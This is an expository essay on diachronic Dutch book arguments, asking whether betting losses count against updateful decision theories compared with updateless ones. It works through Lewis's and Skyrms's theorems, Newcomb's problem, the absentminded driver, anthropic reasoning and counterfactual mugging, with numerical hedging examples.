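# Betting Arguments Against Updateful Decision Theories and Their Dependence on Side-Bets

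## Updateful and updateless agents, and what a betting argument has to show

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it does not know everything that bears on the choice. One way to test a rule of choice is to imagine someone who trades against an agent that follows it. If the agent accepts every trade and the trades together leave it worse off, critics count the loss as evidence against the rule. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, the method goes back to Frank Ramsey, who remarked in passing that a person whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability could have a "book" of losing bets made against him.

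Philosophers have since used the method to ask whether an agent should choose by what it now believes or by the plan it would have made before it learned anything. An *updateful* agent chooses the act with the highest expected utility given everything it has learned. A *policy* assigns an act to every observation the agent might make. An *updateless* agent finds the best policy under its prior, the probabilities it held before the information arrived, and performs the act that policy assigns to its situation. *Ex ante* judgements use the prior, and *ex interim* judgements use the probabilities held at the moment of choice. Critics of updateful choice claim that a bookie can lead updateful agents into losses that updateless agents avoid.

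### One small tree

A fair coin lands out of the agent's sight. A lamp then turns green with probability 80 percent if the coin fell heads and 20 percent if it fell tails. Otherwise it turns red. The agent sees the lamp and either bets or passes. A bet wins $10 if the coin fell heads and loses $10 if it fell tails, and passing pays nothing. Dollar amounts represent utility throughout.

The updateful agent waits for the lamp. It then applies conditionalization, the rule of replacing each probability P(H) with P(H given E) on learning E, which *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) describes as the most famous proposed norm for changing one's degrees of belief. On green its probability of heads rises to 0.8, and a bet is worth 0.8 × $10 − 0.2 × $10 = $6. On red the same sum gives −$6. So the agent bets on green and passes on red. In general, after an observation o, it picks the act a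 that maximizes

Σ_w P(w | o) · u(w, a)

where w runs over the ways the world might be and u(w, a) is the payoff of the act in that world. The updateless agent compares policies instead, and picks the policy π that maximizes

Σ_w P(w) · u(w, π)

where u(w, π) is the payoff in world w to an agent that follows π. The lamp allows four policies. Betting on green only has an ex ante value of $3, betting on red only −$3, and betting always or never $0. The updateless agent also bets on green and passes on red.

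This agreement holds in all ordinary problems. If the payoff in each world depends only on the act the agent performs there, the ex ante value of a policy splits into one term for each observation:

Σ_o P(o) · Σ_w P(w | o) · u(w, π(o))

The act that the policy assigns to green affects only the green term, so the agent can maximize each term separately. Within each term, the factor P(o) scales every act's value equally, so it doesn't change their ranking (the $3 above is half of $6 because the lamp turns green half the time). Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, cite the general result for agents with perfect recall, who never forget what they knew or did. For these agents, a plan is optimal at the outset if and only if they never find a better plan for the remainder while carrying it out.

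### Where the two agents part

A modified version of the case adds a reliable predictor of the agent's behaviour. When the lamp turns green, the predictor pays $20 to an agent that would have bet on red.

| Policy | Ex ante value without the predictor | Ex ante value with the predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on both colours | $0 | $10 |
| Bet on green only | $3 | $3 |
| Bet on red only | −$3 | $7 |
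| Never bet | $0 | $0 |

The best policy is now to bet on both colours. An updateful agent that sees a red lamp still passes, because the bet loses $6 on average and the $20 belongs to the green branch, which did not happen. The policy's expected value can no longer be split into separate terms for each colour, because the payoff in the green branch depends on what the agent does in the red branch.

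The LessWrong wiki entry *Updateless Decision Theory*, on the theory that Wei Dai proposed on that forum in 2009, gives a more familiar case of this kind. Alice threatens to beat Bob up if he steals from her. Once he has stolen, carrying out the threat would only make her worse off, so an updateful Alice doesn't do it. But if Bob seldom steals from people who carry out their threats, a policy of carrying them out may leave her better off overall, even though she is worse off whenever she has to follow through.

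An updateful agent can see the value of such policies before the lamp turns on. Suppose it can commit at that point, which removes the option of passing later. It has learned nothing yet, so its calculation is the same as the updateless agent's, and it commits to betting on both colours. LessWrong calls an agent dynamically inconsistent if, like this one, it would sometimes commit early to a different choice from the one it makes in the moment.

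In Dai's theory, an agent ranks whole policies because its acts in different branches may have to match. In an example from the same entry, someone shows the agent the result of a coin toss and lets it choose between $10 and $20, but pays nothing if a simulation of the agent that sees the other result chooses differently. In Dai's early version, the agent ranked single acts by the prior, so it could choose $10 if it expected its counterpart to do the same, whereas an agent that ranks policies always chooses $20.

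The split also fails when one choice determines what several copies of the agent do. In Piccione and Rubinstein's best-known example, an absentminded driver must leave the highway at the second exit to get home, for a payoff of 4. The first exit leads to a disastrous area (payoff 0), and driving past both exits leads to a motel (payoff 1). He cannot tell the exits apart or remember whether he has passed one. Planning in a bar, he sees that always exiting yields 0 and never exiting yields 1, so he decides to drive on. When he reaches an intersection, he gives each location a probability of one half, and exiting seems to be worth 2. If he acts on that figure, he exits at the first intersection and gets 0.

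Agents other than forgetful people can also have copies. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, mention a program that many users run at once, and an agent that acts both in the real world and in someone else's simulation of it.

### Evidence and causation

The updateful formula does not specify how the agent's own act should affect its probabilities. *Evidential decision theory* (EDT) ranks acts by their expected utility conditional on performing them, so it weights worlds by P(w | o, a). *Causal decision theory* (CDT) ranks acts by the utility they are expected to cause, so it weights worlds by P(w | o, do(a)), where "do" means that the act is treated as an intervention, which gives no evidence about its own causes.

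EDT and CDT recommend different choices in Newcomb's problem. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1,000,000 if a powerful predictor foresaw that the agent would take only the opaque box, and nothing otherwise. An EDT agent takes only the opaque box, because it expects $1,000,000 if it does so and $1,000 if it takes both. A CDT agent takes both, because its choice cannot affect the contents and the two boxes together always hold $1,000 more than the opaque box alone. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) analyse a version in which the predictor is right 75 percent of the time. Taking one box is then worth $750,000 ex ante, and taking both is worth $251,000.

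In their usual forms, EDT and CDT are both updateful, since they condition on the observation o. The dispute over Newcomb's problem is about causation, not updating. The agent observes nothing informative before it chooses, so updateful and updateless followers of EDT both take one box. CDT complicates the ex ante standard. As Cooper and colleagues point out, if the prediction is based on the agent's DNA at birth, a CDT agent that plans at any later date still plans to take both boxes. They therefore define ex ante value evidentially, by conditioning on the policy.

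### Counting observers

Agents with copies must also decide what to believe about the world when several observers in it may have the same evidence. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, an essay on LessWrong, compares several answers. The *self-indication assumption* (SIA) weights each world by how many observers in it have one's evidence. The *self-sampling assumption* (SSA) with a minimal reference class excludes worlds in which nobody has one's evidence and leaves the relative weights of the rest unchanged.

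In the essay's example, ten people are in a room. A fair coin decides whether one of them gets a red jacket (heads) or all ten do (tails), and each person can see only their own jacket. You see that your jacket is red.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Observers in a red jacket | 1 | 10 |
| Probability under SIA | 1/11 | 10/11 |
| Probability under minimal-reference-class SSA | 1/2 | 1/2 |

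The difference shows in the bets people accept. If each wearer is offered a bet that wins $4 on heads and loses $1 on tails, a wearer who considers only her own bet refuses it under SIA, where it is worth about −55 cents, and accepts it under minimal-reference-class SSA, where it is worth $1.50. An updateless agent uses neither rule. It weights worlds by their prior probabilities, and the copies affect the sum only through the payoffs they bring about.

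An updateful agent's theory of choice has to fit its rule for beliefs. The absentminded driver shows this when he can randomize. If he drives on with probability p at each intersection, his ex ante payoff is 4p(1 − p) + p², which peaks at 4/3 when p is 2/3. Under that plan he always reaches the first intersection and reaches the second with probability 2/3, so SIA gives them probabilities of 3/5 and 2/5. A CDT driver holds his conduct at the other intersection fixed, so exiting and driving on are both worth 8/5 to him and he has no reason to abandon the plan. But if he keeps the SIA beliefs and assumes that any new rule he adopts will apply at both intersections, Piccione and Rubinstein calculate that the only plan he will not want to revise is to exit with probability 5/9. That plan has an ex ante payoff of about 1.19, compared with 1.33 for the best plan.

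Tewolde and colleagues pair CDT with SIA, and EDT with a "halving" rule close to minimal-reference-class SSA. Under either pairing, an agent that reconsiders the ex ante optimal plan partway through still endorses it. Cooper and colleagues ask whether the same approach works for problems with predictors. In Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent that gives probability one half to being the predictor's simulation expects taking one box to be worth $499,500 more than taking both. They extend the result to many predictors whose behaviour varies smoothly with the agent's policy, but report discontinuous cases in which no reasonable theory of self-location always reconciles CDT with the ex ante optimum.

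### The steps of the argument

The simplest Dutch book needs no updating at all. Someone believes to degree 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and to degree 0.6 that it will not. She regards 60 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and as a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if it stays dry. She buys both for $1.20 and collects $1 whatever the weather. In a *diachronic Dutch book* the trades come at different times. Each is acceptable when the bookie offers it, and together they lose in every state. An argument of this type against updateful choice runs as follows:

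1. The agent accepts any trade that has positive expected value by its probabilities at the time.
2. A bookie who knows no more than the agent offers it several such trades.
3. The trades together have a bad result.
4. An agent that accepts them is therefore irrational.

The limit on the bookie's knowledge matters because a bookie who had seen the coin could win money from anyone, and the loss would then show only that the agent didn't know how the coin had landed. The last step needs a comparison because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains with reference to Alan Hájek, the threat of a book is a reason to obey a norm only if obeying it offers some chance of escape. An updateless agent can avoid sure losses if it has taken the possible offers into account and may decline them at no cost. One of its policies is to refuse every offer, which has a value of zero, and any package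 of bets that loses in every state is worth less than zero.

A critic who uses a Dutch book against an updateful agent has to show that updating causes the loss. Even if the book is sound, the fault may lie elsewhere, because the agent combines conditionalization with a theory of choice and, where there are copies, a rule for counting observers. Conitzer (2017), in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, treats Dutch books as one way of judging beliefs about one's own place in the world by the actions they lead to, and warns that odd actions can have causes unrelated to the beliefs. Others dispute the steps of the betting argument, and some of them reply that the agent can simply refuse to bet.

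### How bad the result is, and where it comes from

The "bad result" in the third step can be a sure loss or an expected loss. A *sure loss* leaves the agent worse off than it started in every state, as with the two rain tickets. An *expected loss* is a negative ex ante expectation, with a gain still possible in some state. Piccione and Rubinstein describe an expected loss that they call a sort of "money pump". A coin toss determines whether a traveller takes a short road with one intersection or a long road with two, and he cannot tell the intersections apart. At each intersection he assigns the short road a probability of one half, as minimal-reference-class SSA implies. Someone there offers him a bet that wins $1.10 if he is on the short road and loses $1 if he is on the long one. Considered alone, each bet is worth 5 cents to him, so he always accepts. He gains $1.10 on the short road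 or loses $2 on the long one with equal probability, for an average loss of 45 cents.

A *forgone gain* is milder. The agent loses nothing but gets less than another available policy would have given it. Examples are the agent that says $10 when it could have had $20 and the CDT agent that leaves Newcomb's problem with $1,000. Whether a forgone gain counts against an agent depends partly on who would have received it. *Two Types of Updatelessness* separates problems in which the chooser itself does better by following the earlier plan from problems in which the benefit goes to other possible selves that the chooser no longer believes exist. The agent in front of the red lamp faces the second kind of problem, so its $7 shortfall is a weaker objection than a loss it could expect to feel.

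A case can also move from one grade to another when a critic adds trades. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, begin with a single choice in which a CDT agent loses money on average, and then extend the scenario to a diachronic Dutch book. To follow such moves, we need to separate the *base problem*, the decision problem as first described, from any *side-bet* (or side-trade), a trade offered in addition to it. The predictor's $20 is part of a base problem, so the updateful agent misses out on the $7 without any bookie. The traveller's whole expected loss, by contrast, comes from the side-bet at the intersections.

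One more trade would make that loss certain. If the traveller also bets $1.55 at even odds on the long road before the coin lands, he loses 45 cents in total on either road. This is an *ex ante hedge*, a side-bet at fair prior odds that equalizes the total across states. Such a hedge doesn't change the expected total, so it cannot turn a forgone gain into a sure loss. The updateful agent at the lamp still has an expectation of $3. To guarantee this agent a loss, a bookie would have to find side-bets that are unfavourable by the prior but that the agent accepts once it has seen the lamp.

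## The classic book in favour of updating

In 1972 David Lewis proved that such side-bets always exist against an agent that plans to depart from conditionalization. Rescorla (2022) recounts in *An Improved Dutch Book Theorem for Conditionalization* that Paul Teller published the proof in 1973 and credited Lewis, whose own account appeared only in 1999.

Conditionalization applies when E is the strongest proposition that the agent learns, and P(H given E) is then P(H and E) divided by P(E).

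### Lewis's bets with numbers

Suppose an agent gives E a probability of 0.5, and gives H a probability of 0.6 given E. She will soon learn whether E is true. Conditionalization would put her at 0.6 for H if she learns E, but she plans to move to 0.8. A bookie who knows this offers three trades, the first two before she learns anything:

1. She sells him, for 60 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if H is true. The sale lapses if E is false. By her prior she expects to receive 0.5 × 60 = 30 cents and to pay out 0.3 × $1 = 30 cents, so the sale is fair.
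2. She takes a bet that wins 10 cents if E is true and loses 10 cents if it is false. This is also fair.
3. If she learns E, she buys the ticket back for 80 cents, which is a fair price at her new probability of 0.8.

| | E and H | E and not H | Not E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale of the ticket | −$0.40 | +$0.60 | $0 |
| Repurchase | +$0.20 | −$0.80 | $0 |
| Bet on E | +$0.10 | +$0.10 | −$0.10 |
| Total | −$0.10 | −$0.10 | −$0.10 |

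Without the bet on E, she loses 20 cents if E is true and breaks even otherwise. Rescorla (2018), in *A Dutch Book Theorem and Converse Dutch Book Theorem for Kolmogorov Conditionalization*, calls this a weak Dutch book, because it carries some probability of loss and none of gain. The bet on E spreads the loss over every state. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, the sure loss equals P(E) times the gap between the planned probability and the conditional one, or 0.5 × 0.2 in this example. If the planned probability is too low, the bookie reverses the trades.

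An agent might turn down trades that are merely fair. Skyrms suggested that a genuine Dutch book should contain only favourable bets, and Rescorla shows that a bookie can meet this demand by adding a small payment to each trade. If he pays the agent an extra cent for every trade she accepts, she values all three above zero, but she still loses 7 cents if E is true and 8 cents if it is false.

Her mistake is that she will later buy the ticket back, a trade she already considers bad. By her prior, a plan to pay 80 cents for the ticket if E is true is worth 0.5 × (60 − 80) = −10 cents.

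### Levelling the payoff of any policy

Lewis's bet on E is an ex ante hedge, and the same construction works for any policy π in a problem with finitely many states. As before, u(w, π) is the policy's payoff in state w, and V(π) = Σ_w P(w) · u(w, π) is its ex ante value. Let the hedge pay h(w) = V(π) − u(w, π) in each state. Its prior expectation is V(π) − V(π) = 0, so an agent with this prior regards it as fair. Together, the policy and the hedge pay u(w, π) + h(w) = V(π) in every state. If V(π) is negative, the hedge turns the expected loss into a sure loss of the same size.

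One policy can also be certain to earn less than another if each gets its own hedge. In the lamp problem with the predictor's $20 prize, the updateful agent bets on green only, and the updateless agent bets on both colours.

| State | Probability | Green only | Its hedge | Both colours | Its hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, green | 0.4 | $10 | −$7 | $30 | −$20 |
| Tails, green | 0.1 | −$10 | $13 | $10 | $0 |
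| Heads, red | 0.1 | $0 | $3 | $10 | $0 |
| Tails, red | 0.4 | $0 | $3 | −$10 | $20 |

With these hedges, the updateful agent gets $3 in every state and the updateless agent gets $10. The updateful agent's shortfall in every state depends on giving the two agents different hedges. If both held the updateful agent's hedge, the updateless agent would lose $7 in the last state, where the updateful agent gains $3. The certainty of the shortfall is therefore no further evidence against updating, since the same $7 difference in ex ante value existed before anyone offered a hedge.

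The derivation relies on three conditions, one of which is that utility is linear in money. Pettigrew (2020) explains in *Bayesian updating when what you learn might be false* that linearity lets one add the utilities of choices made in separate decision problems. Without it, the value of one bet could depend on the outcome of another.

The expected loss must also be a loss by the agent's own prior. An agent may conditionalize correctly but be wrong about how its evidence arises. Suppose it thinks the lamp matches the coin 80 percent of the time, when the true figure is 40 percent. It bets $10 at even odds on heads when it sees green and on tails when it sees red. It expects to gain $6 but actually loses $2 on average, whichever way the coin fell. A hedge that it considered fair would cost it $4 when the lamp matched the coin and pay it $16 otherwise, guaranteeing it the $6. Catonini and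 Lanzani, in *A Dutch-book trap for misspecification*, prove more generally that agents that apply Bayes' rule to mistaken assumptions of this kind escape sure losses but can accept bets with negative expectation in every state by the true probabilities.

Finally, the hedge must leave the agent's later choices unchanged. After observation o, it adds

Σ_w P(w | o, a) · h(w)

to the value of act a. This sum is the same for every act if the agent's choice gives it no evidence about w, as with the coin and the lamp. An EDT agent in Newcomb's problem is in a different position. With a predictor that is right 75 percent of the time, taking one box is worth $750,000 to her. The hedge that levels this payoff costs her $250,000 if the opaque box is full and pays her $750,000 if it is empty. Once she holds it, one box gives her $750,000 whatever the box contains, and both boxes give her $751,000. So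 she takes both. If the predictor foresees this with the usual accuracy, the box is probably empty, and the bookie who priced the hedge for a one-boxer pays out $500,000 on average.

### What the bookie has to know

The bookie can construct a hedge without knowing which state is actual, but he needs to know the agent's prior, the payoff of its policy in each state, and how it will respond to each observation. Lewis acknowledged that he would have "no safe strategy" against someone whose departures from conditionalization he could not foresee.

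Bas van Fraassen drew a stronger conclusion from this requirement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he pointed out that the book does not work against someone who ends up with a different probability without ever having had a rule for reaching it. *Dutch Strategy Theorems for Conditionalization and Superconditionalization* (2018) therefore states the norm as Plan Conditionalization, a requirement on the updating plan an agent holds before the evidence arrives. Even this may claim too much, since Anna Mahtani's account of incoherence leaves open whether such books reveal incoherence.

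The argument does not require the agent to be certain that she will follow her plan. Suppose she gives a 90 percent chance to moving to 0.8 on learning E, and a 10 percent chance to conditionalizing instead. The bookie replaces the bet on E with one that pays her 11 cents if E is true and she moves to 0.8, and costs her 9 cents otherwise. Her probability of winning is 0.45, so the bet is fair. If E is true, he sells the ticket back at whatever price she then considers fair, and she loses 9 cents in every case. This version requires her to have a definite probability for her own change of mind and to accept bets on it.

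The bookie also doesn't need to know her beliefs perfectly. *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* proves that agents with other updating rules remain open to a sure loss without that assumption. Catonini and Lanzani add that a bookie may find a losing combination by trial and error, and that an investor could assemble one from market assets without a bookie.

### Why conditionalizers escape

Brian Skyrms proved in 1987 that no such book can be made against agents who conditionalize, provided their probabilities obey the probability axioms. In the proof, he values the later trades using the agent's prior probabilities.

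Let the agent be about to learn exactly one of the propositions E₁, …, Eₙ. The bookie offers a trade X now and a trade Yᵢ if she learns Eᵢ, where Yᵢ counts as zero if she would refuse it. She accepts X only if its prior expectation is at least zero. She accepts Yᵢ only if its expectation given Eᵢ is at least zero. By her prior, the whole package is worth

Σ_w P(w) · X(w) + Σ_i P(Eᵢ) · Σ_w P(w | Eᵢ) · Yᵢ(w)

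The sum over X is at least zero, and so is the inner sum for each Eᵢ. The package therefore cannot lose in every state, since that would make its expectation negative. The same reasoning rules out a weak Dutch book. Rescorla extends both Lewis's theorem and the converse to evidence with a prior probability of zero, such as the exact value of a continuous quantity, for which the usual ratio for P(H given E) is undefined.

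The argument fails at the inner sum for an agent who plans to move from 0.6 to 0.8. She evaluates the repurchase using a probability that differs from P(H given E), so a trade that is fair when she accepts it can have negative expected value under her prior.

The formula also splits a package into one term per observation, as the ex ante value of a policy splits in ordinary problems. Updateful and updateless agents therefore agree in those problems, and Lewis's book does not favour either. After E, both agents pay at most 60 cents for the ticket, the updateful agent because her probability for H is now 0.6, and the updateless agent because a higher price would lower the ex ante value of her policy.

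Skyrms's result needs a finite number of bets, or some other limit on how they add up. Lopez-Wild, in *Countable Dutch Book Arguments*, describes an infinite series of bets devised by Vann McGee. A fair coin is tossed until it lands tails. The first bet loses £1 if the first toss is heads and wins £3 if it is tails. The second loses £4 if the first toss is tails, wins £12 if tails first comes on the second toss, and otherwise lapses. Later bets continue the pattern with growing stakes. Each bet has an expected value of £1 for someone who believes the coin is fair, but together they lose £1 no matter which toss first lands tails. Lopez-Wild attributes this loss to the unlimited stakes, because the expected value of the infinite series is not the limit of the expected values of its finite parts.

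The propositions the agent might learn must also be mutually exclusive. Gallow (2019) shows in *Diachronic Dutch Books & Evidential Import* that the theorems fail when the propositions overlap. Take three equally likely states, a, b and c, and an agent who will learn either "a or b" or "b or c". Conditionalizing on either raises the probability of b from 1/3 to 1/2. So she sells a $1 ticket on b for 33 cents beforehand, buys it back for 50 cents afterwards, and loses 17 cents in every state. She can avoid this loss by conditionalizing on the fact that she learned "a or b", rather than on "a or b" itself. If a fair coin decides which proposition she learns when b is true, that fact leaves the probability of b at 1/3.

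### When the evidence may be false

Lewis and Skyrms both assumed that whatever the agent becomes certain of is true. Without this assumption, the original three trades no longer guarantee a loss. Suppose E is false, but she misreads the evidence and becomes certain of E. The sale of the ticket lapses, and she loses 10 cents on the bet on E. But she still buys the ticket for 80 cents, and if H is true, it pays $1 and she finishes 10 cents ahead.

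A bookie who knew that E was false could avoid this outcome, but he would be exploiting information the agent lacks. Rescorla (2023), in *Non-Factive Kolmogorov Conditionalization*, therefore assumes that the agent and the bookie become certain of the same things, true or false. His 2022 theorem shows that agents who do not conditionalize are still open to a sure loss under this assumption.

Pettigrew explains that, in the improved book, the bookie finds a later bet that the agent will accept whichever belief she ends up with. Such a bet exists whenever her prior is not a weighted average of the probability functions she might adopt later. In the running example, the bet wins 20 cents if E and H are both true, loses 80 cents if E is true and H is false, and pays nothing if E is false. She accepts it whether she becomes certain of E or certain that E is false, because its expected value is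 zero in both cases. In the first case, her probability for H is 0.8, and 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 80 = 0. In the second, she expects the bet to pay nothing.

But this bet is worth 0.3 × 20 − 0.2 × 80 = −10 cents by her prior, so at the start she will pay 10 cents to take the opposite side. The two bets cancel, so she loses the 10 cents even if her later certainty was mistaken.

The converse theorem carries over because a book that loses whether or not the evidence is true must lose when the evidence is true, and Skyrms had already ruled that out for conditionalizers.

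### Predictors and copies

The protection Skyrms proved depends on the split into separate observations. In his setting, and in Rescorla's, a trade's payoff in a given state depends only on that state and on whether the agent accepts the trade there, a condition that a predictor can break.

Suppose that instead of offering a prize, the predictor at the lamp charges $20 when the lamp turns green to any agent that would have passed on red. Betting on both colours is now worth $0 ex ante, and betting on green only is worth $3 − $10 = −$7. The updateful agent still passes on red, for the same reason as in the prize version. Before the lamp turns on, a bookie offers the agent a hedge that pays $3 for heads and green, pays $23 for tails and green, and costs $7 on red. The hedge is fair by the prior and does not affect what the agent does at the lamp. The agent accepts it and loses $7 in every state.

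This agent conditionalizes perfectly, so its beliefs are not at fault. Skyrms's theorem doesn't apply, because passing on red costs the agent money on green, and the calculation on red leaves that cost out. The hedge only makes the loss certain, since the base problem already had an expectation of −$7.

Predictors can also cause trouble for the converse proof when the agent's own act is evidence about the state. The proof uses the same probabilities, P(w | Eᵢ), whether the agent accepts or refuses a trade. But if a predictor arranged the outcome in response to the act it foresaw, the trade's ex ante value should be conditional on the agent accepting it. A CDT agent ignores this evidence, so it can accept trades with negative ex ante value even though it conditionalizes on everything it observes.

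Copies and memory loss undermine the proof differently, and Rescorla sets cases of memory loss aside. One difficulty is that the possible observations no longer exclude one another. In the room where a coin toss decides how many people wear red jackets, heads produces one person who sees a red jacket and nine who don't, all in the same world. Another is that the agent may accept the same trade several times. If a trade pays y(w) each time and the agent accepts it n(w) times in world w, its ex ante value is

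Σ_w P(w) · n(w) · y(w)

An agent that uses minimal-reference-class SSA and considers each offer alone leaves out n(w). This is why the traveller on the short or long road valued each bet at 5 cents but lost 45 cents on average. A book in the Sleeping Beauty problem relies on the same kind of repetition, since a coin toss determines how many times a woman wakes without remembering earlier awakenings.

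Either of two changes to the traveller's reasoning would restore the missing factor. If he uses SIA and still considers each bet alone, as a CDT agent would, he gives the long road a probability of 2/3. Each bet is then worth 1/3 × $1.10 − 2/3 × $1 = −30 cents, so he refuses. Multiplying this by the average number of offers, 1.5, gives the expected loss of 45 cents. He can instead keep his probability of one half and reason as an EDT agent that expects to choose alike at every intersection. He then counts a $2 loss on the long road and values acceptance at −45 cents, so he also refuses. A conditionalizer with copies can therefore avoid this book, but only if its rule for counting observers suits its theory of choice.

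## Counterfactual mugging with and without side-bets

In some decision problems, a predictor rewards or charges an agent in one branch for what she would have done in another. The best-known comes from Vladimir Nesov's LessWrong post *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, an imaginary predictor that never lies, tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays her $10,000, but only if it predicts that she would have paid on tails. She first hears of the game after the toss, when Omega tells her that the coin landed tails and asks for the money. She will never meet Omega again, and paying has no other effects.

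| Policy | Heads | Tails | Ex ante value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on tails | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Refuse on tails | $0 | $0 | $0 |

By the time an updateful agent chooses, she gives heads a probability of zero. Paying is then worth −$100 and refusing $0, so she refuses. EDT and CDT agree here, because her payment neither causes the coin to have landed differently nor gives her evidence that it did. The updateless agent uses the values in the last column and pays. Before the flip, followers of EDT and CDT would have agreed to pay, so both theories are dynamically inconsistent in this case, as LessWrong notes.

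The result doesn't require a perfect predictor. Suppose Omega predicts payers and refusers correctly with the same probability r. Paying is then worth 5,000r − 50 dollars ex ante and refusing is worth 5,000(1 − r) dollars, so paying is better whenever r exceeds 50.5 percent.

Without a side-bet, the refuser loses nothing in either state, and on tails she finishes $100 ahead of the payer. The objection to refusing is that she forgoes an ex ante expected gain of $4,950, and she could have gained only on heads.

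The same structure can arise without a stranger who demands money. In a card game by Scott Garrabrant, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats as equivalent to the mugging, Alice draws a high or a low card and may reveal it. Bob can predict her policy but can't see a hidden card. He states his probability that the card is high, and Alice loses more the higher it is, say the square of the probability in dollars. If she reveals only low cards, Bob knows that a hidden card is high, so she loses nothing on low and $1 on high, or 50 cents on average. If she never reveals a card, Bob's probability stays at one half and she always loses 25 cents. An updateful Alice who draws a low card reveals it to save the 25 cents. According to LessWrong, Garrabrant prefers this version because the mugging feels like a trick, whereas Alice creates the situation herself by trying to keep a secret.

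### The hedged payer

Suppose the payer hedges her policy before the toss by betting $5,050 on tails at even odds. On heads, she collects $10,000 from Omega and loses $5,050 on the bet. On tails, she pays Omega $100 and wins $5,050. She gets $4,950 either way, while a refuser who makes no bet gets $0 either way and so does worse in every state.

As in the lamp case, this holds only because the two agents hold different bets. If the refuser held the payer's bet, they would again finish $100 ahead of the payer on tails.

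The payer also has to place the bet before the toss, when Nesov's agent has not yet heard of Omega. An agent who knows about the game early enough to hedge may also be able to commit. An updateful agent who can commit would commit to paying, and with the same hedge she could collect the same $4,950. According to LessWrong, there is general agreement that anyone who can commit in advance should. The hedged comparison therefore counts against an updateful agent only if she can bet on the coin but can't commit to paying.

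Philosophers disagree about how much such cases matter. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne argued in 2004 that a decision rule is not defective if it leads to disaster only for agents who cannot bind themselves. By that standard, the gain an agent forgoes by refusing to pay is no objection to updating. In *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010), Meacham shows that this principle has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory and recommends rejecting it.

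### Selling a commitment and then the release

A bookie can turn the forgone gain into a sure loss by selling the agent a commitment he is willing to undo. In this example, an updateful agent learns of the game before the toss and knows she would refuse to pay on tails.

1. The bookie sells her, for $4,000, a contract that obliges her to pay Omega on tails. She believes that it is binding. It raises the value of the game to her from $0 to $4,950, so she expects to come out $950 ahead.
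2. If the coin lands tails, the bookie offers to release her for $50. Paying Omega would cost her $100, so she accepts.

Omega foresaw that she would buy the release, so it pays her nothing on heads.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff she expected when she bought the contract | $6,000 | −$4,100 |
| Payoff she receives | −$4,000 | −$4,050 |
| Payoff without any trades | $0 | $0 |

Both trades looked good to her when she made them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes this general problem, in which a series of choices serves an agent's concerns badly even though each choice seems to serve them well.

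The release, unlike a fair hedge, lowers the ex ante value of her policy. Excluding the price of the contract, planning to honour it is worth $4,950 by the prior, and planning to buy the release is worth 0.5 × $0 − 0.5 × $50 = −$25. On tails she considers only the $50 she would save, because she no longer gives any weight to the $10,000. An updateless agent would turn down the release and would not have needed the contract.

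The book fails if the agent foresees the offer of release. She can then predict that she will accept the offer and that Omega will know this. Even ignoring its price, the contract would bring her nothing on heads and cost her $50 on tails, so she declines it and ends with $0 in both states.

Partial foresight can be enough. If she gives probability q to the bookie offering a release, and thinks Omega will know whether he does, the contract is worth

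4,950(1 − q) − 25q = 4,950 − 4,975q

dollars to her. She pays $4,000 for it only if q is below about 19 percent. The bookie can charge a more suspicious buyer less, but if she thinks the offer even as likely as not, he can't get more than about $2,460.

She has good reason to be suspicious. Nesov mentions a similar arrangement, a contract with a third party under which the agent loses $1,000 if she doesn't pay Omega, but rules it out because his agent learns of the game too late to sign it. Even with earlier notice, the contract would be weak, because once the coin has landed tails, the third party gains nothing if she pays Omega, and both would profit from cancelling the contract for a fee below $100. A commitment that removed her option to refuse would be worth the $4,000.

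The bookie also knows that he will offer the release, and the agent does not, which is hard to reconcile with the condition that he know no more than she does. The sure loss is therefore weaker evidence against updating than the forgone gain. Even if she recognizes that the trades lead to a loss and avoids it, she ends with $0 rather than an expected $4,950.

### Paying after the coin has landed

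In Nesov's own version, the agent has made no commitment and knows that the coin landed tails. One reader of his post argues that she should still pay. If Omega instead told her that it would have given her $10,000 had it not predicted that she would refuse to pay on tails, she would wish she were the sort of person who pays. Before the toss, Omega is as likely to tell her this as to ask for $100, so it is good to be that sort of person, which means paying when Omega asks.

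Another reader replies that the two visits are no longer equally likely. Omega has already tossed the coin, so handing over $100 cannot raise the chance of receiving $10,000. Someone who refuses on these grounds can still agree that she would have been better off, in expectation, as the sort of person who pays, but deny that this gives her a reason to pay now. The dispute is over whether an act is rational because it is part of a rational policy.

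Another comment on the post tries to make paying feel natural. A sweepstakes company comes to your house with its last two $100 tickets, one of which will win $10,000. You are out, so your friend Bob buys one for you, and it loses. He asks for his $100 back. Many people would repay him, since he made a good purchase on their behalf. But as other readers point out, you and Bob are still friends, and you want him to do such favours again. It is also unclear whether Bob would have kept the $10,000 if you were someone who wouldn't repay him for a losing ticket. If he would have given it to you anyway, the case differs from the mugging, where you receive the prize in one branch only if you would pay in the other.

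On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, a coin toss might produce real branches in which the agent receives the $10,000, so she could justify paying as a benefit to her many counterparts there. Nesov also rules out this justification by stipulating that the coin is deterministic and lands the same way in almost all branches.

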